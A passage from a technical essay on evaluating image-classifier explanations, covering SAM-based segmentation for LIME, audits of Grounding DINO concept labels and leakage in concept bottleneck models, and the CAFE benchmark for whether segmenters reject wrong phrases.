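Researchers have questioned LIME's default segmentation algorithm, quickshift, since at least 2019. That year, *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* concluded from biological images that other algorithms suit LIME better. *LIMEcraft* (2021) lets users select segments by hand, because automatic ones can mislead on medical images, partly hidden objects and patterns such as zebra stripes. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) tested many combinations of methods for segmenting images, hiding segments and scoring their importance. The segmentation method had a significant effect on the paper's proxy for explanation quality, while the formula for calculating importance had little effect.

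DSEG-LIME, by Knab and colleagues, is a version of LIME that uses SAM as the segmenter. SAM receives a grid of 32 by 32 points and returns masks, some of which lie inside others, such as a windscreen inside a car. The method discards masks smaller than 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a tree, with parts below wholes. By default LIME scores only the top level, so a car is one segment. At depth two, LIME runs again and also scores the parts of the highest-ranked objects. Pixels that SAM left unassigned join the nearest segment, so some background can end up in an object's region.

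The evaluation used 100 selected images, 97 real and three synthetic. Knab and colleagues adjusted four classical algorithms (SLIC, quickshift, Felzenszwalb and Watershed) to produce about as many segments as SAM, roughly 21 per image. An explanation consisted of up to three segments with coefficients well above the average.

Unlike the deletion curve in the document experiment, their deletion check hides the whole explanation at once and counts the images whose predicted class changes. The preservation check hides everything except the explanation and counts the images whose class stays the same. High counts are good in both checks. Incremental deletion hides segments one by one, most important first, and measures the area under the confidence curve up to the point where the class changes, so a low value is good. The table gives results for plain LIME on four classifiers, with SAM's result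 before SLIC's in each cell.

| Classifier | Deletion check (of 100) | Preservation check (of 100) | Incremental deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB4 | 72 / 39 | 77 / 74 | 1.12 / 0.81 |
| ResNet-101 | 56 / 40 | 48 / 42 | 0.59 / 0.59 |
| ViT-384 | 82 / 74 | 37 / 27 | 1.00 / 0.93 |
| ConvNext | 67 / 64 | 46 / 43 | 0.87 / 0.61 |

SAM has its largest advantage on the deletion check for EfficientNetB4. This is the paper's main result, but the advantage shrinks to three images on ConvNext. Watershed did slightly better than SAM on preservation with EfficientNetB4 (79 against 77). On incremental deletion, SAM never beats SLIC under plain LIME, but its score on EfficientNetB4 improves to between 0.44 and 0.50 under three modified versions of LIME, well ahead of SLIC. This is odd because the same modifications hardly change the deletion and preservation results.

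The deletion and preservation checks can disagree because an image often contains more evidence than the classifier needs. If the explanation is a dog's head, the classifier may still answer "dog" from the head alone, so preservation succeeds. Hiding the head may leave a recognisable body, so deletion fails. Hiding the whole dog removes both head and body. This probably explains much of SAM's lead, because its deletion result falls from 72 to 45 at depth two, where LIME can pick out parts of objects. Its preservation result falls from 77 to 63, below SLIC's 74.

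The segments also differed in size, even though their number was matched. On EfficientNetB4, the average explanation had a size score of 0.17 with SAM, 0.15 with SLIC and 0.12 with the other three algorithms. The evaluation did not include random segments of equal area as a control, as Eisenberg and colleagues did, so part of SAM's lead on the deletion check may come from hiding more of the image.

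The results also depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. In a variant of the preservation check with a different background, SAM scored 63 instead of 77, and SLIC scored 36 instead of 74. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that filling hidden segments with a fixed value can bias such checks and suggest generating realistic replacements.

They also limit their claims to images that need no specialist knowledge. They expect classical segments may work better when meaningful features depend on expertise or the scene is hard to divide. In their example, a hermit crab barely stands out from the sand, and SAM returns the whole image as a single segment. LIME then has only one coefficient and can't rank regions, whereas SLIC at least provides segments to compare.

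### What people preferred

Knab and colleagues also ran a user study with 87 people and 20 of the images. The main text describes all of them as crowdworkers, but the appendix lists 59 crowdworkers and 28 unpaid people from near the research group. For each image, participants saw the predicted class and five explanations, one for each segmenter, and ranked the explanations from 1 (least effective) to 5 (most effective). The SAM explanations had an average rank of 4.16, compared with 3.25 for Felzenszwalb's in second place, and were ranked most effective in 1,042 of 1,740 rankings.

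The paper's scores are average ranks. Every ranking uses each number from 1 to 5 once, so the five averages must add up to 15. A result of 4.16 means people usually preferred the SAM explanation to the other four. They could have given the same ranking even if they had found all five unconvincing.

The ranking measures plausibility, because the participants had no information about what the classifier had used. They judged which pictures best explained a concept such as "airplane", and a clean outline of an aeroplane is a good answer even if the classifier relied on the runway. In the wolf and husky experiment, raters would probably have preferred an outline of the husky to a patch of snow, although the snow decided the prediction. To test whether people can tell plausible explanations from accurate ones, researchers would need images for which they know what the classifier used.

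They hid each segment by painting it in its average colour, which may even favour the object over the background. Sky or snow looks almost the same afterwards, but a dog becomes a flat silhouette. LIME may then score the background too low, which would make the explanation look more natural.

Even when the classifier relies on the object, a mask of the whole object can fail to show which of its features mattered. Knab and colleagues tested a picture of a horse-zebra cross, which EfficientNetB4 labelled "zebra" with a probability of 0.17. At depth one, the explanation highlighted the entire animal. At depth two, it highlighted zebra-like patterns on the animal, which explain much better why the classifier did not choose "horse".

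### Shapley values over SAM's masks

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Explain Any Concept*, also took their segments from SAM but replaced LIME's linear fit with Shapley values. A segment's Shapley value is the average change in the classifier's score when that segment joins a set of other visible segments. For n segments,

φ_i = (1/n) Σ_k A_i(k), with k running from 0 to n − 1,

where A_i(k) is the average change over all sets of k other segments. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the score of the full image and that of the fully hidden one. For the bright-shape detector with its shape cut into four pieces, each piece's segment would get 0.25, whereas LIME gives each about 0.125.

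The number of possible sets doubles with each extra segment. Even with random sampling, one image took more than 24 hours on the full classifier. Sun and colleagues therefore trained a small substitute model for each image that reuses the classifier's last layer. On ImageNet photographs, the method scored 83.4% on insertion, compared with 76.6% for LIME with superpixels. On deletion, where lower is better, it scored 23.8%, compared with 25.3% for LIME.

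In another test of plausibility, they asked six graduate students which of eight explanations was the most understandable. Three students judged each of 200 images. At least two of the three agreed on 184 images, and they chose the new method for 137 of these.

Sun and colleagues changed both the segmenter and the scoring, so their comparison with LIME cannot show which change helped. Knab and colleagues compared the two SAM-based methods directly, using 50 images and a ResNet classifier. The Shapley method passed the deletion check on 38 images and the preservation check on 35, while DSEG-LIME passed on 27 and 20. The Shapley method's explanations were also smaller, but it took 327 seconds per image instead of 8. They attribute its better results to its use of the classifier's internal representations, which also means that it does not work with every model. How importance is calculated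 can evidently matter a good deal, although Pihlgren and Främling found otherwise for the methods they tested.

Sun and colleagues are also concerned about specialist images. SAM performed less well in preliminary tests on some other kinds of image. They warn that an explanation built on an irrelevant concept could mislead a doctor.

### Showing the classifier only LIME's top segments

Chowdhury and Dubey (2026), in *MOXIE*, applied a preservation test to medical images. They fine-tuned one classifier on microscope images of blood cells and another on photographs of skin lesions, and took 50 test images from each set. Four classical algorithms (SLIC, Felzenszwalb, Watershed and Voronoi) divided each image into about 100 segments. They kept the five segments that LIME scored highest and blacked out the rest.

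The classifier's confidence in its original answer fell from 0.99 to almost zero in one skin image and from 1.00 to zero in one blood-cell image. These are illustrative cases, but confidence fell by more than 0.9 in 76–80% of the blood-cell images, depending on the segmenter.

LIME's results look much better on the skin images as a group, but its explanations have little to do with that. The classifier labelled 38 of the 50 as "nv", the dataset's code for ordinary moles, and stayed almost fully confident when only about 1% of the image was visible. It probably gives that label to nearly any dark image. A preservation check therefore needs the classifier's answer for a fully hidden image as a baseline.

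MOXIE, Chowdhury and Dubey's method, searches for sets of segments that minimize two measures. The first, f₁ = |p_kept − p_orig|, is the change in confidence when only those segments are visible. The second, f₂, is the share of segments kept. An evolutionary search returns a front, a collection of solutions in which none is better than another on both measures. Each run tries 2,500 masked images, the same number LIME was given.

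The comparison with LIME uses hypervolume, which for a single solution is the area of a rectangle, (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂). For a front, it is the total area covered by the solutions' rectangles, so adding a solution can never reduce it. MOXIE had the higher hypervolume on all 50 images in both collections, with all four segmenters. But LIME was scored on one solution of fixed size, while MOXIE was scored on a whole front and had optimized f₁ and f₂ directly.

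For the skin image with a confidence of 0.99, LIME's five segments had a confidence change of 0.992, which gives a hypervolume of about 0.008. One of MOXIE's solutions kept 36% of the segments and had a change of 0.299, so it alone gives a hypervolume of 0.701 × 0.64 = 0.45. Adding two smaller solutions from the same front raises the total only to 0.48. Most of MOXIE's advantage comes from showing more of the image, which LIME could not do with a limit of five segments. A fairer test would build a front from LIME's top 5, 10, 20 and 40 segments.

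The same results are less lopsided when judged by how often MOXIE's front contained a solution that was better than LIME's on one measure and no worse on the other. This happened in only 27–39% of cases for the blood cells, but in 94–97% for the skin images.

The fronts also leave it unclear what the skin classifier relies on. In the example above, a solution made up mostly of the central lesion left a confidence of only 0.02, while the solution that restored it to about 0.7 included surrounding skin and parts of the image border. The classifier may rely on the surroundings, or its confidence may drop because it was never trained on lesions against a black background. Filling the hidden area with ordinary skin would help to separate the two possibilities. Chowdhury and Dubey leave evaluation by medical experts to future work.

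The number of segments in an explanation doesn't show how much of the image it covers. In the experiment, Watershed and Felzenszwalb needed the fewest segments for a given confidence, so their explanations seemed the most compact. But their segments vary in size, and in the example images the ones they kept covered more of the picture than those from SLIC or Voronoi. Five segments out of 100 can be 5% of an image or a third of it, so an auditor should also report the area in pixels. The experiment didn't include a pretrained segmenter such as SAM, for which segment counts could be more misleading because a single mask may cover a coat button or an entire bus.

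## Checking Grounding DINO's concept labels against human labels

An auditor can swap a segmenter or an object detector as long as it is still part of the system. Grounding DINO only labelled the training images for VLG-CBM, the concept bottleneck model by Srivastava and colleagues, and is not part of the finished model. An audit therefore has to compare those labels with human ones.

### How the detector's errors enter the classifier

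Grounding DINO is an open-vocabulary detector, so it accepts any phrase as a prompt. Srivastava and colleagues prompt it on each photograph with only the concepts that a language model has listed for the photograph's class, and they keep boxes with a confidence above 0.15. Concepts without a box get the label 0, including every concept that isn't on the class's list. They use these labels to train a concept layer on top of an existing image encoder, and a sparse linear layer then predicts the class from the concept scores.

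If the detector mistakes barred branches for striped wings, the classifier learns the mistake. Prompting by class adds another kind of error. Suppose "red plumage" is on the list for cardinals but missing from the list for summer tanagers, which are also red. Every tanager gets 0 for "red plumage" because the detector was never prompted for it. The classifier may then learn a concept that means "looks like a cardinal", which predicts the species well even though it is a poor description of the bird.

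Srivastava and colleagues checked the detector's labels against human concept labels on CUB, a collection of bird photographs. At the threshold of 0.15, precision averaged 0.72 across concepts and recall 0.97, so more than a quarter of the "present" labels were wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.20 lowered recall to 0.87 but left precision almost unchanged at 0.71, so the false detections were evidently about as confident as the correct ones.

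The VLG-CBM paper argues that the false detections have minimal effect, citing the classifier's accuracy and example images. Accuracy is weak evidence for this. With about five concepts per species, VLG-CBM named the bird correctly in 75.8% of the photographs, but a layer of random concepts reached 68.9%, because the image encoder had already learned to recognise the species. Leaving out the training crops, which removed all information about box positions, changed accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Crowdworkers also compared VLG-CBM's explanations with those of two older methods. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant a tie, VLG-CBM averaged 3.33 against one and 3.38 against the other. These ratings show a slight preference for VLG-CBM, but they measure how plausible the explanations seemed.

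### The audit on birds, faces and shapes

Debole and colleagues ran a broader check in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, comparing three machine labellers with existing annotations on three datasets. CUB has 200 bird species and 112 concepts, such as "buff upperparts". CelebA has celebrity photographs with 39 concepts, such as "goatee", and the task is to predict gender. Shapes3d has computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts for colours, sizes and shapes, and the task is to tell whether the scene contains a red pill.

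They fixed the vocabulary in advance by turning each human annotation into one short phrase and requiring every method to use the same phrases. This gives each machine label exactly one human label to match, which would be impossible with concepts generated by a language model. The table shows precision and recall, averaged over concepts.

| Labeller | Birds | Faces | Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.32 / 0.30 |
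| Grounding DINO | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.64 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.13 / 0.13 |

LLaVA-Phi3 is a small model that answers questions about images. CLIP had an advantage over the other two models because Debole and colleagues used some human labels to convert its similarity scores into yes-or-no answers.

Grounding DINO looks excellent on birds. On faces, it misses nearly half of the concepts that people marked, and almost half of its "present" labels are wrong. On shapes, more than four in five of its "present" labels are wrong. Debole and colleagues suggest that labelling models do well when their training included similar phrases and images. They doubt that the models lack the concept of a colour, and think it more likely that the artificial scenes are too unlike ordinary photographs.

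### Whether the bird labels already contained the species

The audit's precision of 0.97 on birds is far above the 0.72 that Srivastava and colleagues found with the same detector, dataset and confidence threshold. The difference could be due to how the phrases were given to the detector.

Koh and colleagues, who selected the 112 bird concepts, took a majority vote within each species, so every photograph of a species carries the same labels. Suppose a species has 30 of the 112 concepts. If a detector receives only those 30 phrases, every detection counts as correct, and even a detector that drew a box for every phrase would get perfect precision and recall. With all 112 phrases, the same detector would have a precision of 30/112, or 0.27.

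According to the appendix to the preprint by Debole and colleagues, the prompt for LLaVA-Phi3 names the image's class before asking whether a concept is present, an approach they describe as similar to VLG-CBM's. They don't give the phrases sent to Grounding DINO. VLG-CBM normally uses a separate list of concepts for each class, so the detector probably received only the concepts listed for each bird's species. If so, that would explain why its precision is almost perfect while its recall is lower. It would also explain why the detector does so much worse elsewhere, since "male", "female" and "no red pill" have no obvious lists of concepts. Running the detector again with all 112 phrases on every bird would settle the question. Until then, the 0.97 is poor evidence that Grounding DINO can recognise a concept such as a buff nape.

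Naming the class in the prompt is risky for faces as well. If the prompt says that a photograph shows a man, the model can answer "no" to lipstick without using the image. That answer will usually be right, but it will be based on the man's gender rather than on whether lipstick is visible.

### Measuring what the classifier learned

Debole and colleagues then trained classifiers on the machine labels and measured the quality of the learned concepts in four ways. Concept AUC measures how accurate the concept scores are, and the other three test for information that a concept score shouldn't contain.

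Their leakage score measures how much better the model's concept scores predict the class than the human labels do. They first rank the concepts by how strongly the human labels correlate with the class, from weakest to strongest. They then train one linear classifier to predict the class from the human labels for the weakest concept, and another to predict it from the model's scores for that concept. The gap is the second classifier's F1 minus the first's. They repeat this with the two weakest concepts, then three, until all the concepts are included. Leakage is the average gap, with negative gaps counted as zero, divided by the average room for improvement, which is 1 minus the average F1 of the classifiers that use human labels.

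Suppose we predict gender from the concepts "blurry", "smiling" and "wearing lipstick", adding them one at a time. The human labels give F1 scores of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90, and the model's scores give 0.80, 0.85 and 0.88. The gaps are 0.30, 0.25 and −0.02. The negative gap counts as zero, so the average is 0.55/3 = 0.183. The human labels average 0.667, which is 0.333 below a perfect score, so leakage is 0.183/0.333 = 0.55. The first gap is the clearest sign of leakage, because whether a photograph is blurry should reveal almost nothing about gender. A "blurry" score that predicts gender with an F1 of 0.80 must contain information about something other than blurriness.

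Debole and colleagues tested the measure on simulated data. Random concepts scored 0.02 and noisy copies of the true ones 0.001, while concepts with the class deliberately mixed in scored between 0.58 and 0.96. But the true concepts in the simulation were continuous numbers, whereas in the real datasets the human labels are yes or no and the model's scores are graded. A graded lipstick score can separate faint lipstick from bright red, so it can predict gender better than a yes or no even if it encodes only lipstick. Some of the measured leakage may come from this difference. The field has no standard measure yet, and Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025), in *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed a different one based on the contribution of irrelevant concepts.

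For disentanglement, a random forest predicts each human-labelled concept from all of the model's concept scores. The result is 1 if every score helps to predict only one human concept, and 0 if every score helps equally with all of them. This measure is too strict when concepts naturally occur together, because even an accurate lipstick score will help to predict heavy makeup. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* argues that disentanglement measures don't suit concept learning for similar reasons. Impurity, the fourth measure, therefore compares the model's concepts with the relationships already present among the human labels. An impurity of zero means the learned concepts add no unwanted relationships.

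The table compares VLG-CBM with a CBM trained on human labels.

| Dataset | Training labels | Label F1 | Concept AUC | Leakage | Disentanglement | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Human | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Birds | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Faces | Human | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Faces | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
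| Shapes | Human | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Shapes | Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

On faces, VLG-CBM's leakage of 0.92 means that its concept scores close almost the entire gap between prediction from the human labels and perfect prediction. A user might read that the model chose "male" because of a goatee and a necktie, but the scores behind those names mostly encode gender. The sparse final layer, which Srivastava and colleagues recommend to control leakage, did not prevent this.

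The model's F1 of 0.52 on shapes shows that its concepts contain little information about the class. They therefore have little to leak, so the low leakage is not evidence of good concepts. Debole and colleagues give this warning about inaccurate classifiers in general. On birds, all images of a species share the same human labels, so those labels already identify the species very well and a model's concepts can hardly do better.

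Bad labels are not the only cause of leakage. The classifier with human labels still had a leakage score of 0.41 on faces. A classifier trained on LLaVA-Phi3's labels had a concept AUC of 0.51, higher than VLG-CBM's, but leaked more, at 0.99. In the 2026 final version of their paper, Debole and colleagues report no direct correlation between label quality and leakage. Disentanglement and impurity, by contrast, closely follow concept AUC, with correlations of 0.86 and −0.76 across 75 trained models, so these two measures add little independent evidence.

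### The scale of concept AUC

Debole and colleagues define concept AUC as the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it. Random guessing gives 0.5, so an AUC of 0.32 would mean that VLG-CBM usually scores faces without the concept higher than faces with it, and that reversing its scores would raise the AUC to 0.68.

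That is hard to believe, especially because ten of the twelve results for machine-labelled classifiers are below 0.5. The paper mentions no rescaling. The numbers look more like average precision, where random guessing scores the share of images that have the concept. If the colours, sizes and shapes are evenly distributed, this share averages about 0.12 on shapes. VLG-CBM's 0.24 would then be twice the level of guessing rather than far below it.

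Later results on the same faces support the reading that the audit's scores are average precision. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports average precision of 0.27 for VLG-CBM and 0.70 for a CBM trained on human labels, close to the audit's 0.32 and 0.75. These results don't prove which metric the audit used, because the classification task and image encoders differed. The gap between the two kinds of training label is large whichever metric it was, but a score of 0.32 isn't enough to conclude that the concepts are worse than chance, even though it is below 0.5.

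### Noisy annotations, better labellers and larger vocabularies

Human labels can be unreliable too, so when the detector disagrees with them, it isn't necessarily wrong. CUB's annotators recorded how certain they were, and one of the options was "guess". CelebA's concepts include "attractive", "big nose" and "young", on which people will disagree. For other CelebA concepts, such as "no beard" and "blurry", it is unclear what box a detector should draw.

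This objection can't explain the results on shapes, where the software that drew the scene also supplied the labels. The problem there is the phrases. They describe eight sizes, from "miniscule object" through "slightly big object" to "enormous object", and a person who saw only one scene couldn't apply them consistently either. The colours are clearer, though "azure", "blue" and "navy blue" are somewhat ambiguous. Results for each concept would show how much of the 0.18 comes from the sizes.

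Debole and colleagues expected larger models such as Llama 3.2 Vision to label concepts better, but left them out because they cost more to run and developers of these classifiers seldom used them. The final version of the paper still reports only the three original labellers, all small or old by 2026 standards, so its figures shouldn't be taken as the limit of machine labelling. A stronger model wouldn't remove the problem of prompts that reveal the class, and might even be better at guessing which concepts usually go with that class.

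The fixed vocabulary puts VLG-CBM at a disadvantage in accuracy. It originally used 723 concepts for the birds, compared with 112 in the audit. Debole and colleagues acknowledge that their label scores are lower than the published ones. However, the classifier with human labels reached 0.69 with the same 112 concepts, so the vocabulary does not explain the gap between it and VLG-CBM, which reached 0.60. A larger vocabulary also adds more scores that can carry hidden information about the class.

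The additional concepts are not always sensible either. VLG-CBM's bird vocabulary included "a loud, melodious song" and "a trackpad or mouse". Both survived the filter that deletes concepts with no boxes, so Grounding DINO must have drawn at least one box for each. A single false detection is enough to keep a concept, and one is likely with a low threshold and thousands of photographs. Grounded SAM 2, which combines Grounding DINO with a segmenter, also accepts prompts that don't fit the image.

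### Teaching concepts where to look

VLG-CBM gets boxes from its detector but does little to ensure that a concept's score depends on the right part of the image. Two methods from 2026 train for this directly, using locations that people marked.

The Evidence-Aligned CBM by Yan and colleagues produces a map for each concept, showing how strongly each location in the image supports it. The classifier uses the map's average as the concept score. During training, one objective matches the features of an annotated region to the right concept, and another rewards high map values inside the region and low values outside. A third rewards the model when blurring the region lowers the concept score more than blurring another part of the object does. After training, the model needs only the image.

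To test the maps, they centred a 90-by-90-pixel window on the point with the strongest evidence and counted a hit if the window touched the annotated region.

| | Birds: hits | Birds: concept precision | Faces: hits | Faces: concept precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | 22.4% | 19.5% | 17.5% | 27.4% |
| Evidence-Aligned CBM | 98.4% | 32.1% | 99.9% | 73.2% |

The window covers about a sixth of the image, so a peak on the chin can count as a hit for the lips. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would give the same hit rate or a lower one. VLG-CBM's results may understate how accurate its maps are, because any concepts its filter deleted count as misses.

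The strongest evidence comes from a comparison within their own model. Without the three region objectives, the hit rate on birds fell from 98.4% to 17.8%, while class accuracy (85.9% to 86.2%) and concept precision (32.0% to 32.8%) barely changed. You cannot tell from either of these two measures that the concepts rely on the wrong places. An audit that only compares concept labels, like the one by Debole and colleagues, would also miss this fault.

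The Evidence-Aligned CBM had a higher hit rate than all twelve competing methods on each of six datasets, even with concept labels and regions on only 5% of the training images. A developer could therefore spend a small budget on human annotation instead of relying entirely on a detector. However, concept precision on birds remains low, at 32.1% for the best method. VLG-CBM's 19.5% is also far below the 0.79 it scored in the audit, possibly because labels for individual photographs are harder to predict than labels that are the same for a whole species.

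Ramachandram (2026), in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, uses a fixed table to assign each concept to one of twelve attention maps for bird parts such as the beak, wing and throat. The score for throat colour, for example, can use only the throat's map. To align the maps with the right parts, training pulls each one towards points that people have marked on the birds.

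Without marked points, the strongest spot in a map was within one image patch of the correct point in only 8.0% of cases. Marking points on 27 training images raised this to 52.8%, and marking all 5,394 raised it to 70.4%. Class accuracy was 86.4%, 88.5% and 88.9% respectively. The fixed table guarantees less than it appears to, because the encoder has already mixed information from across the image into each patch. As Yan and colleagues point out, features at one location may describe something elsewhere, so a map that sits exactly on the throat can still reflect evidence from the wing.

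Neither method tests Grounding DINO's labels or reports the audit's leakage measure. Ramachandram provides related evidence by training the model in two ways. Joint training adjusts the concept scores to help predict the class, while sequential training fixes the concepts before the final layer learns to use them. With all 312 bird attributes, joint training reached 89.0% accuracy and sequential training 77.1%. The joint model also pointed to the right part more often (70.8% of cases against 64.2%), but its concept scores shared about twice as much information with the class (0.660 against 0.321).

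When Ramachandram randomly corrupted half of the concepts, the sequential model's accuracy collapsed but the joint model's hardly changed. The joint model's exact scores evidently encoded information about the species beyond whether each attribute was present. Its attention was in the right place more often than the sequential model's, but its concept values were less faithful to the attributes they named, so correct location doesn't rule out the leakage that the audit found. A developer who wants concept values that a person can read and correct may have to give up some accuracy, about twelve points in this experiment.

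## Testing whether segmenters reject a wrong concept

Grounding DINO's precision on birds may be high only because it received no wrong phrases to reject. To test whether a model can reject them, an auditor has to give it phrases that don't apply to the image and count how often it returns nothing. The test is just as important for segmenters that take phrases, because they return a precise outline along with the name. A patient may not recognise the mistake when a segmenter outlines a harmless mole and labels it "melanoma", whereas anyone can see that an outlined teddy bear isn't a "polar bear".

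### SAM 3's presence score

SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, takes a short noun phrase such as "striped cat" and returns a mask for every object that matches it. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, divide this task into two questions. A presence score estimates the probability that the concept appears anywhere in the image. The model also proposes up to 200 candidate objects and estimates how well each one matches the phrase, assuming the concept is present. The final score of candidate i is

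s_i = p(concept is in the image) × p(candidate i matches, given that the concept is in the image).

In the evaluation, a mask counts only if its score, the presence score multiplied by the match score, is above 0.5. A mask with a presence score of 0.9 and a match score of 0.8 scores 0.72 and is kept. If the presence score is 0.4, no mask can pass, however well it matches. The two scores are separate because recognising an object often requires the whole scene, while outlining it requires local detail.

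The paper also reports that SAM 3 has difficulty with specialised concepts outside its training, such as aircraft types and medical terms, especially in unusual images such as thermal ones. It handles phrases with one or two attributes but not longer descriptions. According to the model card, its behaviour is undefined for subjective phrases such as "magnificent painting", and nobody should use it for subjective judgements about people or objects. That rules out some concepts used in bottleneck models, such as "attractive" in CelebA.

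### Scoring the name and the mask

Carion and colleagues score the two parts of the task separately. The image-level Matthews correlation coefficient (IL-MCC) measures whether the model correctly decides that a concept is present or absent, and ignores the quality of the masks. Let TP and FN be the numbers of valid phrases that the model accepts and rejects, and FP and TN the numbers of invalid phrases that it accepts and rejects. Then

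IL-MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

IL-MCC is 1 if every decision is right, 0 if the decisions are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every decision is wrong. The positive micro F1 (pmF1) measures how well the masks match the true ones, using only phrases that apply to the image. It combines precision and recall, pooled over those phrases. The overall score is cgF1 = pmF1 × IL-MCC, with pmF1 in per cent.

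On SAM 3's own benchmark, the model has an IL-MCC of 0.82 and a pmF1 of 65.9, compared with 0.94 and 77.0 for people. The developers trained it with hard negatives, which are phrases for absent concepts that an earlier SAM 3 had wrongly accepted. Going from none to 30 per image raised IL-MCC from 0.44 to 0.68 but barely changed pmF1, which went from 62.4 to 62.8. Adding the presence score raised IL-MCC from 0.77 to 0.82 and lowered pmF1 by two points. Mask quality, as measured by pmF1, is therefore a poor guide to whether a segmenter will reject a wrong phrase.

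### 2,146 edited photographs

*From Pixels to Concepts* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAFE, a benchmark that tests whether segmenters reject a phrase that is plausible but wrong. Each of its 2,146 edited images comes with a mask of one object, a valid phrase and a misleading phrase. The segmenter should return the mask for the valid phrase and nothing for the misleading one.

The largest group has 1,111 images with surface edits, which give an object the pattern of something else. A suitcase with a giraffe's markings is still a "suitcase", and "giraffe" is the misleading phrase. Another 593 images have context edits, which change only the background. A teddy bear in a snowy landscape is still a "teddy bear", not a "polar bear". The remaining 442 have material edits, which keep an object's shape but change what it is made of. When an aeroplane becomes a cloud of the same shape,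 the valid phrase is "cloud" and the misleading one is "real airplane".

The photographs and masks come from COCO, LVIS (which has many rare categories) and SAM 3's own benchmark. Gemini 3, an AI model, wrote the editing instructions and both phrases, and an image generator made the edits. The instructions excluded doubtful cases. For example, a cat on a city street did not count as a context edit, because cats are often found there, and a marble toilet did not count as a material edit, because it is still a toilet. People then discarded images with visible flaws, misplaced masks or implausible edits. Three reviewers checked the rest, and an image was kept only if at least two of them approved it. This left 4.4% of the 48,423 edited images. No segmenter was used in the selection, so the error rates below were not inflated by choosing images on which a particular model had failed.

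### Wrong names on accurate masks

The false-positive rate is the share of misleading phrases for which a segmenter returns at least one mask above its threshold. CAFE has equal numbers of valid and misleading phrases. If a segmenter accepts a share a of the valid ones and a share b of the misleading ones, the formula for IL-MCC therefore simplifies to

IL-MCC = (a − b) / √((a + b)(2 − a − b)).

Liang and colleagues report b and IL-MCC, which are enough to calculate a. The acceptance rates in the table are percentages, and those for valid phrases come from this calculation.

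| System | Valid phrases accepted | Misleading phrases accepted | Misleading, material edits only | IL-MCC | pmF1 | cgF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 80 | 21.2 | 66.3 | 0.590 | 65.4 | 38.5 |
| OWLv2 with SAM | 80 | 23.6 | 62.7 | 0.564 | 49.5 | 27.9 |
| YOLO-World | 89 | 47.6 | 89.6 | 0.444 | 47.6 | 21.1 |
| OpenSeeD | 49 | 14.9 | 63.3 | 0.365 | 41.3 | 15.1 |
| Grounded SAM 2 | almost 100 | 94.5 | 99.3 | 0.165 | 60.3 | 9.9 |
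| SAM 3 with GPT-5.5 as verifier | 97 | 13.5 | 29.2 | 0.843 | 75.1 | 63.3 |

For SAM 3, 65.4 × 0.590 gives 38.6. The published 38.5 differs only because the two factors are rounded.

SAM 3 accepts 10.3% of the misleading phrases after surface edits and 7.9% after context edits, but 66.3% after material edits. Material edits make up a fifth of the images and cause nearly two thirds of its false acceptances. SAM 3 usually outlines the edited object well even when it accepts the wrong name for it. In almost every false acceptance, the mask overlaps the object with an IoU of at least 0.3, and raising that threshold to 0.7 hardly changes the count.

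Grounded SAM 2, which uses SAM 2 to outline what is in Grounding DINO's boxes, accepts nearly every phrase, valid or not. Its pmF1 is only five points below SAM 3's, so a test of mask quality alone would make the two look similar. Srivastava and colleagues ran Grounding DINO at an even lower confidence threshold, 0.15 instead of 0.20, to label VLG-CBM's training images.

A low false-positive rate can be deceptive too. OpenSeeD accepts fewer misleading phrases than SAM 3, but only because it also rejects about half of the valid ones. cgF1 has a different flaw. It is the product of pmF1 and IL-MCC, so when IL-MCC is negative, worse masks raise the score. On material edits, OpenSeeD is worse than SAM 3 on both pmF1 (6.6 compared with 43.8) and IL-MCC (−0.613 compared with −0.241), yet its cgF1 is higher (−4.0 compared with −10.5).

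### Whether a cloud can be an aeroplane

One objection to the material edits is that SAM 3 may be applying a looser definition of the phrase. People often call a statue of a horse a horse, and the annotation guide for SAM 3's data deliberately leaves open whether "person" includes a person in a painting. To avoid this problem, Liang and colleagues added words such as "real", "living" and "functional" to the misleading phrases, so that a crystal dove is clearly not a "living dove". The result then depends on one adjective. If phrases such as "real airplane" were rare in training, SAM 3 may treat them much like "airplane", and the 66.3% would partly reflect this rather than a failure to distinguish cloud from metal.

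This can't be the whole explanation, because SAM 3 accepts only about 42% of the valid phrases after material edits, by the calculation above. A valid phrase such as "cloud" needs no special adjective. For 37.8% of these images, SAM 3 misses the object under its valid name and also outlines it under the misleading one. An auditor could separate the two causes by prompting SAM 3 with "airplane", "real airplane" and "cloud" on each edited image, and with "airplane" and "real airplane" on ordinary photographs of aeroplanes.

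An explanation should use words the way its reader does. In COCOLogic, for example, calling a statue beside an empty chair a "person" would change the label from "Empty Seat" to "Occupied Interior". The neat outline of a human figure would look like good evidence to the reader.

### A reasoning model as verifier

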